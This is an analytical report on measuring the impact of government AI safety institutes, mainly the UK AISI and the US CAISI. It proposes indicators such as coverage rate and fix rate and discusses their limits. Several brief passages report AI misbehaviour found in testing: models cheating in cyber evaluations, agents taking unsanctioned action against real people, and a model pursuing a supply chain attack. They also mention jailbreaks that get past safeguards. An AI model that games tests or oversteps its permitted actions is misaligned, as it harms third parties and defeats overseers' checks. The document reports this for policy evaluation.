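# Measuring the impact of government AI safety institutes: the proposed indicators and their limits

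## What government AI safety institutes do and what they report about themselves

A government AI safety institute is a public body whose technical staff study and test advanced AI models. Private companies, called developers, train nearly all of these models, and the ones mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institutes mostly look at frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable when released. The United Kingdom set up the first institute in November 2023, the month it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States started its own the same year, and other governments followed.

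Most government AI safety institutes cannot compel developers to act, so they ask for access, test what they are given and share what they learn. This makes their effect hard to see, and much of what the public knows about their performance comes from the institutes themselves or the ministries that fund them.

### Origins and changes of name

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out the British case for an institute. It argues that developers were doing most of the testing of the most advanced models, that nobody outside the companies could verify the results, and that some tests need very sensitive national security knowledge that only a government has. The paper gave the new AI Safety Institute (AISI) the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. This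 goal is modest, because a government can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it.

A year later, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, counted ten equivalent bodies in their review *Our First Year*. These bodies were about to hold the first meeting of an international network. AISI has since added bilateral arrangements with several countries, including an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June.

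On 14 February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director presented the change as a clearer and more focused remit (Beaumont, 2025). The international network also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The US body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025, NIST announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain within NIST (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive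 order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term can mislead because researchers use it for a hypothetical AI that beats humans at every conceivable task (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). The "SI systems" in CAISSI's documents are ordinary commercial AI models.

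### What the institutes do

AISI's first task is to test AI models. The 2023 paper listed four areas to test: abilities that would help someone do harm, such as hacking or work on biological weapons; damage to society, such as manipulation or bias; the strength of safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests; and signs that a model might escape human control. AISI does some of this testing before the public can use a model, which is called pre-release testing, and some on models already on the market.

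Research is the second job, and it ranges widely. AISI ran a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, which appeared in the journal *Science*. In October 2026 it published work on whether filtering the training data of freely downloadable biological models makes them safer. (It does, but the protection may not survive further training.)

The institutes also build tools. AISI's best known is Inspect, a software platform for testing AI models, which it released as open source in April 2024. In the US, CAISSI worked with the company Scale AI on a chemistry test called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they got roughly half the questions right and usually answered even when they had recognised a question as risky.

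The institutes also give advice. AISI briefs departments and runs exercises with national security officials. CAISSI issues guidance for industry, most recently on preparing for incidents during model training and testing.

The last main function is international work, in which the two oldest institutes have different aims. AISI has organised joint tests and supplied the secretariat for an international scientific review of AI risks. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US body's own description of its duties, CAISSI's international task is to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help secure US dominance of international standards. CAISSI also assesses models from adversary countries, including for hidden malicious behaviour. Marking CAISSI down for failing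 to build a common international approach would judge it against a goal it was not given.

### What they cannot do

The founding paper said that AISI "is not a regulator", that it would have no responsibility for release decisions, and that its testing would never aim to label a system safe. Three years on, the position is much the same. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British law. They concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will give access to new models before release, disclose incidents, or act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one.

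In 2024, an earlier Commons committee had already raised concerns about press reports that AISI could not get access to some models for the testing that developers had agreed to at Bletchley, Computer Weekly reported. Later that year, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, but AISI has not since gained the power to demand access. The MPs now want it to have that power. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, they recommend giving the power to stop a release to a separate regulator, with AISI supplying technical evidence.

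The American arrangement is also voluntary. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST still describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary. Even so, CAISI may be moving closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, from October 2026, relays a report that three senior CAISI officials will go to work for White House staff, and notes that CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

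The most important fact for measuring these institutes is that they cannot compel developers to cooperate. If an institute tests eight of ten major releases one year and five of ten the next, it may have become worse at its job, or one developer may have stopped cooperating. Similarly, when a company fixes a weakness that an institute pointed out, it does so by choice and might have found the weakness anyway. Because institutes depend on developers' goodwill, they also have some reason to criticize developers gently in public. Outsiders can't easily know whether this has ever softened a published result.

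### The path of one test

An institute that wants to test a new model before release usually needs the developer's permission, because the model exists only on the developer's computers. If the developer refuses, the missing test lowers the institute's coverage rate, which is the share of qualifying releases that it tested beforehand. An institute can test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without permission, but usually only after they are public. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is an example.

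If the developer agrees to testing, it and the institute settle what access the institute gets and for how long. The model may be unfinished. AISI, for example, has published tests of what it called a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It also matters whether the model's safeguards are on, because testers prefer them off when measuring what the model can do but need them on when testing whether they hold.

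Ilott and Leung describe three testing methods. Automated benchmarks give a quick measure of a model by asking it hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model. Human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, give some people the AI and measure whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task. Scores need a human baseline for comparison. On the AI Security Institute's own set of biology questions, people with a PhD in the subject average 40 to 50 per cent, and the institute's staff first saw a model exceed that in 2024.

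Evaluations can go wrong. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Updates on AISI's work* includes a post reporting that models cheated in every one of the institute's cyber capability evaluations, and another showing that a model's measured ability rises when testers let it use more computing power. Testing can also cause harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Its follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued a software supply chain attack.

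Testing may produce a finding, which is a weakness, capability or behaviour that the institute reports to a developer or a government. A typical finding is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, told Parliament that AISI also suggests mitigations to the companies. The developer then decides whether to correct the fault, correct part of it, dispute it or release the model regardless. The fix rate measures this stage as the share of findings that the developer verifiably corrected, and an institute can work it out only if it is allowed to test again.

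The last step is reporting the results, often in more than one version. The government gets its own account, while the public may get a shorter one, a later one or none. Ilott and Leung say this is because results often contain sensitive material and the AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot release them all. AISI began evaluating models in November 2023 and released its first public analysis of trends in frontier AI, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025.

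### What the British government claims for AISI

AISI's parent department assessed it in the annual report and accounts for the year to 31 March 2026, which DSIT (2026) published on 14 July. Emran Mian, the department's top official, wrote that AISI was now the leading government capability in the world for AI safety and security research. As evidence, he wrote that it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, published the Trends Report, secured access agreements with the major frontier developers and grown to over 100 technical staff, and that its Inspect platform had become an international reference point. Each of these five is a candidate indicator that could be properly defined and counted every year.

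AISI's most quotable figure is the number of models it has tested, a running total since 2023. It had tested 16 by November 2024. Beaumont gave the total as "more than 30" in December 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, gave the same figure in April, and Mian repeated it in July. Either AISI tested very few new models in the early months of 2026 or nobody updated the number. The total also combines models that AISI saw before release with models that were already public, which are very different achievements. In a Commons exchange of May 2026 recorded by Westminster Brief, the government's speaker went further, calling AISI one of the only labs in the world that "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models. "Engaged with" could cover anything from a full test to a meeting.

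Access agreements could make a good indicator if outsiders could read their terms. Mian did not name the companies, but Beaumont lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind and memoranda between the government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. The memoranda all include commitments to work with AISI, which are much weaker than a right to test each model before its release.

The staff figure is the easiest to believe but the least informative about results. AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, so its technical team has roughly tripled, which increased what AISI could do. For Inspect, the candidate indicator is use. Beaumont says governments, companies and academics around the world work with Inspect and its sister tools, but neither he nor Mian gives a number of users or an example of a decision that depended on an Inspect result.

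The department named the Trends Report as a key achievement of the year. The report's publication is easy to verify, but its headline result, that AI performance in some areas doubles every eight months, describes the models rather than AISI's impact. Assessing that impact would mean finding out who in government read the report and what they then did differently.

Mian left out the claim that comes closest to reporting a real-world effect. Beaumont wrote in December that AISI's biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. He added that such work had led to concrete mitigations, but did not say how many of the vulnerabilities the companies had fixed.

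All of this is the government's own account. Mian ran the department that funded AISI, Narayan was a minister in it and Beaumont runs AISI itself, so the three appearances of "more than 30" count as one source. The Commons committee, which is independent of the government, called AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but that is a judgement of its reputation and not a check on the figures. DSIT published formal indicators in the same annual report, but none of them measures AISI's work. The series of figures may also have been broken already. Eight days after the annual report came out, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that DSIT's functions would go to other departments and that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which will have to decide whether to keep counting the same things.

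## Deciding what an institute should change and choosing indicators

Before the Cabinet Office can choose what to count at AISI, it has to decide what AISI should change. The answer has to go beyond testing models, because a test changes nothing until somebody acts on the result. Evaluators normally work this out by writing a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how spending money should lead to a result, including everything that has to go right on the way.

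### From inputs to impact

The May 2026 edition of the *Magenta Book*, the UK's current evaluation guidance for all of central government, uses a basic model with four stages. Inputs are the money and effort that go in, outputs are what the programme produces, outcomes are the early and medium-term results, and impact is the long-term result. For an institute, it helps to define the last two more strictly. Outcomes are changes in how other people, such as developers and officials, act, and impact is the final change in risk or harm.

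The arrows between the stages matter more than the stages. At each arrow, evaluators write down their assumptions, such as that the intended users will take up the programme and change their behaviour as a result. They also write a "negative programme theory", a list of the reasons the steps might not happen. This helps them find the weakest assumption early and collect evidence on it.

The guidance separates evaluations of process, impact and value for money. An institute could do well in a process evaluation by running every test on schedule and within budget, even if no developer changed anything. One of the impact questions in the guidance is "What would have happened anyway?", which is probably the hardest for an institute to answer.

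The United States has put a similar scheme into law. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, updated in 2010, requires federal agencies to publish strategic plans and yearly performance plans, then report results against them. The law distinguishes output measures, which record activity or effort, from outcome measures, which compare results with a programme's purpose. If an agency can't express a goal as a number, the White House budget office can let it describe in words what a minimally effective programme and a successful one would look like. This option could suit an institute, since a successful year is easier to describe in words than in numbers.

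### One chain, worked through

Suppose a government wants fewer people to use AI to make biological weapons, and funds an institute to help. DSIT's annual report gives AISI's funding as £240 million in a passage about research budgets for the four years from April 2026, which would be £60 million a year if the figure covers that period. The money pays for staff, the staff run tests, the tests produce findings, developers correct the faults, would-be attackers get less help from AI, and fewer attacks succeed. Money and staff are inputs, tests and findings are outputs, corrections are an outcome, and fewer successful attacks are the impact.

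| Arrow | Assumption behind it | What could test the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Money to staff | Specialists accept government pay and stay | Vacancies and departures in senior technical jobs |
| Staff to tests | Developers hand over models early enough, with safeguards off where testers need that | Coverage rate |
| Tests to findings | Models show in a test what they can do outside it | Serious faults that outsiders find after the institute has finished |
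| Findings to corrections | The developer agrees, has time, and fixes the fault and not only the example | Fix rate, after a second test |
| Corrections to less help for attackers | Attackers have no equally good model to switch to | Effort needed to get the same help from other models |
| Less help to fewer attacks | AI help was what the attackers lacked | Attack records, which are far too sparse to use |

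The assumption about tests is weaker than it looks. AISI has already found models cheating in its cyber evaluations, and shallow access to models is a further problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, points out in *Safety first?* that evaluators who can only observe how a model behaves will struggle to rule out unforeseen capabilities, because they don't know what was in its training data. Many evaluators who spoke to the institute's researchers also thought current practices served companies better than the public or regulators.

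Fixing a flaw that an institute reports doesn't always reduce risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. An institute reports 40 jailbreaks to a developer, which fixes 30 of them. The developer's own testers would have caught 18 of those before release, so 12 fixes are due to the institute. In 8 of those 12 cases, an attacker could get the same help from a freely downloadable model. Only the other 4 fixes make an attacker worse off. An annual report would probably include the number of jailbreaks reported, and a good one would also include the number fixed. The 4 fixes might still be worth the institute's whole budget if one of those jailbreaks would have helped somebody start an epidemic, but nobody could tell this from the number reported.

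This stage should also include a negative programme theory, an account of how the institute's work could backfire. For example, a developer might cut its own testing because a government now does some of it for free. The institute would then find more faults, since more would be left to find, but the models would be no safer.

### Other routes to a safer result

That chain runs through developers, but an institute can also have an effect by informing officials. AISI's founding mission was to minimise surprise, and the AI Security Institute now describes its goal as understanding AI risks "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe". On this view, a finding that a developer ignores still counts if ministers learned of the danger in time to prepare. A good outcome to measure would be warning time, the number of months between the responsible department hearing about a dangerous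 capability and that capability becoming widely available. None of the activity counts in the government's account of AISI measures anything close to this.

A third route is through customers. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers the US road safety agency as a model. The agency crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Buyers look at the ratings, so manufacturers build safer cars to get better ones. The comparison is attractive, partly because a star rating makes the institute's effect visible. But DSIT said when it founded AISI that testing would never aim to label a system safe, so AISI can't use this route without changing its mandate.

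The American body needs a different causal chain. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, and CAISI's duties include helping industry develop voluntary standards. The natural outcomes to track are how many companies adopt the standards and what they change to comply.

A government might want several of these results, but it should still say which comes first, because they can conflict. For example, a developer will share more with an institute that keeps its findings confidential, but customers then benefit little from the institute's work.

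### Why institutes count activity

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can see the work their staff do and whether they can see the results. He used this to explain why agencies differ so much in how they can be managed.

In what Wilson called a production agency, managers can see both the work and its results. A tax office is one, because a manager can check what the clerks do and how much money comes in. In a craft agency, managers can see the results but can't watch the work. In a war, for example, army commanders can't watch all their soldiers fight, but they learn who won. In a procedural agency, managers can watch the work but can't see the results. In peacetime, for example, army officers can inspect every drill but can't know whether the training works until there is a war. In a coping agency, such as a school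 or a police patrol, managers can't see either the work or the results very well.

An institute looks most like what Wilson called a procedural agency, such as the peacetime army. Its director can see which models staff tested, how long they took and what they wrote, but not whether their work prevented an attack. Wilson thought managers of such agencies end up caring more about how staff do the job than about whether it works. AISI and its parent department mostly report tests run, tools released and people hired, which fits this pattern.

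The fit isn't perfect. Even the director can't fully see the work, because a test that finds nothing looks the same whether the model was harmless, the tester was unskilled or the model hid what it could do. Members of Parliament and the public see much less because many results stay confidential, so to them an institute is closer to a coping agency.

Some parts of an institute's work are also easier to judge than the whole. If an institute is allowed to retest a model after the developer tries to fix a jailbreak, it can see whether the jailbreak still works, whatever the developer's engineers did. In Wilson's terms this is craft work, with a visible result. Maintaining software such as Inspect is closer to production work. Different tasks therefore need different indicators, and an institute shouldn't judge all its work by the part that is easiest to see. Wilson warned that managers of production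 agencies tend to favour results they can measure over those they can't.

### What the British government measures

DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 lists 12 indicators under four outcomes: six for growth and prosperity, four for technology adoption and skills, one for public services and one for trust. AISI comes under the trust outcome, "technology you can trust", which also covers online safety and cyber security.

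The only indicator for this outcome is the percentage of UK adults who report experiencing potentially harmful online content or behaviour in a four-week period. Ofcom, the communications regulator, collects it by survey. The figure was 63 per cent in spring 2022, 68 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, and 66 per cent in summer 2025. It can't be used to measure AISI's impact, because it would almost certainly have been the same if AISI had closed in 2024.

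It isn't a very good measure of online safety either. The outcome puts particular emphasis on children, but the indicator covers adults. DSIT acknowledged that part of the rise since the series began came from adding new categories of harm to the list, which now has about 50. The latest survey took place in June and July 2025, before new child protection rules came into force in August and DSIT adopted the outcome in December, so it can't show whether anything done under the outcome worked.

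AISI fits the rest of the report just as awkwardly. Its £240 million appears under growth and prosperity and its achievements under trust, so readers have to look in two chapters to compare cost with results. None of the department's ten principal risks at the end of the year was about harm from advanced AI. The closest was failing to spot important technologies, which DSIT treated as a threat to the country's strategic advantage.

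Some of this comes from upheaval. From April to December 2025, DSIT worked towards three different outcomes: economic growth, government productivity and "empowering citizens". It set them out in an internal delivery plan for the year that it did not publish, so outsiders can't check whether the plan contained a measure for AISI. A change of Secretary of State then brought in the four new outcomes. In December 2025, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, noted in its *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) that work to define outcomes and metrics was still under way. In the July 2026 reorganisation, the UK government separated online safety from AISI by moving it to the department for culture and media. The announcement did not say who would keep the indicator.

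DSIT asked more of other bodies. UKRI funds most public research, and its *Objectives and Key Results 2026 2027* (2026) sets out measurable results for April 2027 and states that DSIT will hold the agency to account for them. When an MP asked how the government would judge its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, the minister gave criteria that include growing and keeping important AI companies in the UK and attracting private capital (Narayan, 2026, *Sovereign AI Fund*). Research and investment also take years to pay off, so the difficulty of measuring results doesn't fully explain why AISI has no indicator. AISI's smaller budget might explain it, since DSIT and its bodies spent over £15 billion in the year, most of it through UKRI, and a department can reasonably watch its largest budgets most closely.

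DSIT had rules that could have filled the gap. In its evaluation strategy, DSIT (2025) said that evaluation should cost about 1 to 10 per cent of a programme's budget, which for £240 million is £2.4 million to £24 million. It also promised a steering group for every programme above £40 million that went through its Investment Committee. DSIT acknowledged that it is hard to know what would have happened without the spending, that benefits can take decades, and that links between a programme and its results are indirect. It was writing about science and technology programmes in general, but all these obstacles apply to AISI.

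Britain's main performance report has no indicators for its institute, but governments may have published some elsewhere. According to CSIS, Japan's institute belongs to an information technology agency, South Korea's to an electronics research institute and Singapore's to a university centre. Indicators could be in the plans of any of these hosts, just as American ones would be in the plans of NIST or the Department of Commerce.

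### Who has proposed goals or indicators

Most outside proposals cover what institutes should do, but few cover how to tell whether it worked. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the Japanese, British and American bodies and found that safety evaluations were central to all three. This finding is descriptive, but it suggests that indicators should start with evaluations. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an expert workshop in Oxford that produced a broader list of roles, including setting standards and coordinating outside testers. A broad list makes measurement harder, since an institute that does badly at one role can always point to another.

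In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed that the network choose topics that are urgent and important, that suit the institutes' skills, and that the members would do better together than separately. These criteria are for choosing work in advance, but an evaluator could apply the last one afterwards by asking what a joint test found that a single institute would have missed.

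CSIS proposed the nearest thing to a performance plan, also for the network. It argued that members should know what they want from cooperation, since it takes staff time and money from small teams. CSIS recommended a public statement of goals, a research agenda, meetings perhaps every six months, and deadlines at the gatherings in San Francisco in November 2024 and Paris in February 2025. These are easy to check, but they are all outputs, and a network could publish its agenda on time and meet twice a year without affecting any model. By April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, described the network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing commitments.

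The same paper rates AISI "adequate" for accountability, based on its published evaluations, its Inspect platform and the Trends Report. This is a useful judgement of openness, but an institute could publish everything without having any effect. The paper also notes that AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months. Evaluators will have to restart any indicator tied too closely to the mandate each time the mandate changes.

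*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries against conditions that anyone can check. For research capacity, these include whether a national institute or research programme exists, whether the government funds safety research, whether it has published a risk report since 2024, and whether domestic institutions take part in international research or joint evaluations. This method takes little effort to apply and its results are hard to dispute, but each condition is only met or not met. A country that has published one risk report since 2024 gets the same credit as one that has published twenty, and the rating gives a country that passes no reason to improve.

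The institutes have offered few indicators of their own impact. In early 2024, the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. This target was specific and had a deadline, but it measured an input. Later that year, the AI Security Institute said there had been "no playbook" for what such a body should be, which is fair. Its review of 2025 lists activities, such as strengthening its own mission, culture and leadership.

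*Guardrails for growth*, written by MPs, argues for new laws because developers can withhold early access, keep incidents quiet or ignore a public assessment that differs from their own. These three behaviours may be the most useful starting point for choosing indicators, although the MPs didn't intend them as such. They are outcomes, and an institute could record each year whether each company had done them.

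### Five tests for an indicator

A valid indicator changes when the institute does its job better or worse. The quickest check is to imagine that the institute closed last year and ask whether the number would be different. The survey of harmful online content fails this check. The fix rate does better, but it includes faults that developers would have caught themselves, and estimating how many requires causal methods. Validity also depends on a stable definition. If AISI started counting small updates as separate models, its total would rise faster with no extra work.

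A count needs a denominator. "More than 30 models" means little without the number of models there were to test. DSIT's broadband indicator is a percentage, with 86 per cent of UK premises able to get a gigabit connection in July 2025, against a target of 85 per cent by the end of that year. DSIT's count of new billion-dollar start-ups has no denominator. It fell from 37 in 2021 to 6 in 2023, then rose to 16 in 2025. DSIT explained the fall by pointing to similar declines in other countries, which is a reasonable defence but also shows that the raw count is weak evidence of the department's performance. Similarly, an institute's count of tests would drop in a year when developers released few models, even if the institute tested every one.

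**Timeliness.** National research spending figures reach DSIT's report about two years late, and the newest citation figures in its July 2026 report were for 2022. Such delays are tolerable for a research system that changes slowly, but AISI has estimated that AI performance in some areas doubles every eight months, which is an eightfold increase in two years. An institute's indicators therefore need to come out at least yearly, and information about a fault is most useful before the model is released. Early figures can be wrong, though. Those for the UK's digital sector showed a fall in 2023 that became a rise when statisticians revised them.

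**Cost.** Some indicators, such as a count of published reports, cost almost nothing, but the informative ones usually cost more. A fix rate, for example, requires a second test, which takes up the same scarce staff who should be testing the next model. The 1 to 10 per cent in DSIT's strategy is a reasonable guide to the total cost. Indicators can also reduce trust, since a developer that expects to see its record in a table may share less. Publishing one figure for all developers together reduces this problem, but then nobody can see which company is ignoring the institute's findings.

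An indicator is weak if the people it is used to judge can improve it without improving anything else, and they have more reason to do so once a target depends on it. An institute could choose easy models to test, or report one jailbreak as five findings. Developers can also manipulate the numbers, which is less usual in public-sector measurement. A company could offer its minor models for testing and hold back the important one, and the institute's count of tested models would still look excellent. It helps if someone outside the institute writes the definitions, if the rules fix in advance which releases count, and if an auditor with security clearance can check a sample of the confidential cases.

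## Counting the models tested before release

The figure British officials quote most about AISI is the number of models it has tested, but there is still no total to compare it with. To produce that total, an institute has to decide which tests, models and releases to count.

### The published counts

The latest British count is the "more than 30" models that Beaumont announced in December 2025. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put CAISI's total at "more than 40 such evaluations". These figures aren't comparable, because AISI counts models and CAISI counts evaluations. Testing one model three times could add three to CAISI's total but only one to AISI's.

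Neither figure shows how many models an institute tested before release. The phrase "such evaluations" follows a sentence about testing before release, assessment after release and "other research", and NIST specified only that some of the 40 involved unreleased models. In an appendix to its Trends Report, the AI Security Institute said it had access before public release only "in some cases". Its total also includes open-source models where relevant, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), by the British technology trade association techUK.

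Outsiders can count only some of the models AISI tested before release. By late October 2026, the titles and summaries of the posts listed on its website identified three: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The true number is almost certainly higher, since AISI said it had begun such testing by February 2024 and explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mostly shared results inside government and with the companies.

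Secrecy also makes it easy for others to get the figure wrong. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported 22 anonymised models and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Beaumont attributed 62,000 vulnerabilities to one exercise that AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan, so the 22 models are probably just the ones in that exercise.

Beaumont introduced the British total by claiming that AISI had tested more frontier systems "than ever before". Because the total is cumulative, this would be true in any year with at least one new test. AISI tested 16 models in its first year and perhaps 15 to 20 in the next 13 months, despite having far more staff.

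### Which tests to count

For the total to be useful, an institute has to separate tests before release from tests after it, because only the first kind can change a model before the public gets it. Testing after release is still valuable, and institutes do both for some products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI used that access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. It found two new security vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that succeeded about half the time. A count limited to tests before release would include the preparation but leave out the attack, so an institute should publish two numbers, one for each kind of test.

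The count also depends on what is treated as a separate model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its upgrade had the same name but were different enough for a new evaluation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have different names and performed differently. Counting every small update would inflate the total, but counting only new names could miss an update that makes a model considerably more dangerous.

A reasonable rule is to count each public release once and publish which version the institute tested. The version matters because a developer may keep training a model or change its safeguards after the institute finishes testing. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI launched the product with stricter cyber safeguards, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. An institute can fairly count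 this as a test before release, but not as a test of the product customers received.

### The coverage rate

The coverage rate is the share of qualifying releases that an institute tested beforehand, so unlike a raw count, it accounts for how many releases qualified. Suppose an institute tested 12 models before release last year. Its coverage rate was 60 per cent if 20 releases qualified, but 40 per cent if 30 did. The institute did the same work in both cases, so whoever defines "qualifying" has a large influence on how well it appears to perform.

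The definition has to apply to the count of tested models as well. Suppose that 3 of the 12 tested models were small, cheap versions that the stricter definition excludes. The institute then tested 9 of 20 qualifying releases, or 45 per cent. If it counted its tests under the wider definition and the releases under the stricter one, it would still report 60 per cent.

AISI has come close to defining which models should be counted. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that AISI concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general ability. One way to identify these systems in advance was by the computing power used to train them, which tends to increase with ability. This focus was a sensible use of a small team, but it provides a poor denominator for calculating the share of models tested. Developers don't always disclose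 their computing power, and the rule excludes models that are slightly behind the best but easier to misuse.

A strict "match or surpass" rule would exclude two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, even though anyone can remove their safeguards. In July 2026 AISI estimated that they had the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Including such models lowers the highest coverage rate an institute can reach, because it usually gets them only once they are public. If 6 of 30 qualifying releases come from developers that won't share models early, the rate can't exceed 80 per cent, however good the institute is.

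Counting companies is simpler, but it has the same weakness. When CAISI signed its May agreements, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part in testing before release. It named Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Meta, which also trains large models, so the claim depends on what counts as "major".

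An institute should fix its definition in advance and publish the list of qualifying releases at the end of the year. It could also report both a narrow and a wide rate. If the two moved in opposite directions, readers would know that the institute was covering the leading models better and the rest worse, or the reverse.

### Days, risk areas and staff

Two tests that count equally can differ enormously. The table below uses invented figures for three releases, with five possible risk areas.

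| | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Near-final | Early | Public |
| Days of testing before release | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Risk areas tested | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Staff-days spent | 300 | 15 | 120 |
| Added to total of models tested | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Added to coverage rate's numerator | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Releases A and B add equally to both numbers, though B took a twentieth of the work. Release C got much more attention than B but adds nothing to the coverage rate.

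The length of the testing window matters more as tests get longer. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to finish AISI's hardest cyber test, so testers could fit only two full runs of that length back to back in a five-day window. They can run many copies at once, but they have time to revise the test based on a result and rerun it only once or twice. One fix is to count a release as covered only if the developer gave the institute a minimum period, such as ten working days. Institutes should record both the days they were offered and the days they used, since either the developer or the institute may be responsible for a short test.

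To measure coverage of risk areas, it's better to count combinations of model and area than models alone. The AI Security Institute's Trends Report covers chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, safeguards, loss of control and effects on society, but the institute noted that it doesn't apply all its methods in every domain. Suppose an institute covers four areas and 20 releases qualify, giving 80 combinations. It tests 12 models for cyber abilities, 8 for biology, 6 for safeguards and 4 for loss of control. It has then covered 30 combinations, or 37.5 per cent, even though it has tested 12 of the 20 models, or 60 per cent, in at least one area. Not every combination is equally urgent, but the breakdown shows which risks the institute is neglecting.

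Staff effort is the hardest of the three to interpret. AISI's technical team has grown much faster than the number of new models it tests each year, so it now tests far fewer models per person. It may have become less efficient, or it may be testing each model much more thoroughly. Much of the work also happens before any model arrives. In its first year, AISI spent thousands of hours building sets of tests, which it can reuse on every later model. Dividing a single year's staff time by the number of models tested would make an institute look inefficient in years when it builds new tests.

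### When models outgrow the tests

An institute could test every qualifying release in every risk area, with plenty of time, and still learn little because its tests were too easy. A test shows the least a model can do. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it certainly has that ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, but it may be able to do more. A test ceiling occurs when the best models pass nearly everything, so testers can't tell a good model from a much better one.

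In 2026 AISI reached a limit on what its cyber tests could measure. It measures cyber ability partly by time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In February it estimated that the horizon at 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, even with a cap on how much text each could process. Without the cap, AISI could no longer have calculated a reliable horizon.

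AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack, were not much more durable. AISI had two, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both, solving the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. AISI acknowledged that the ranges were easier to attack than a well-defended company because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

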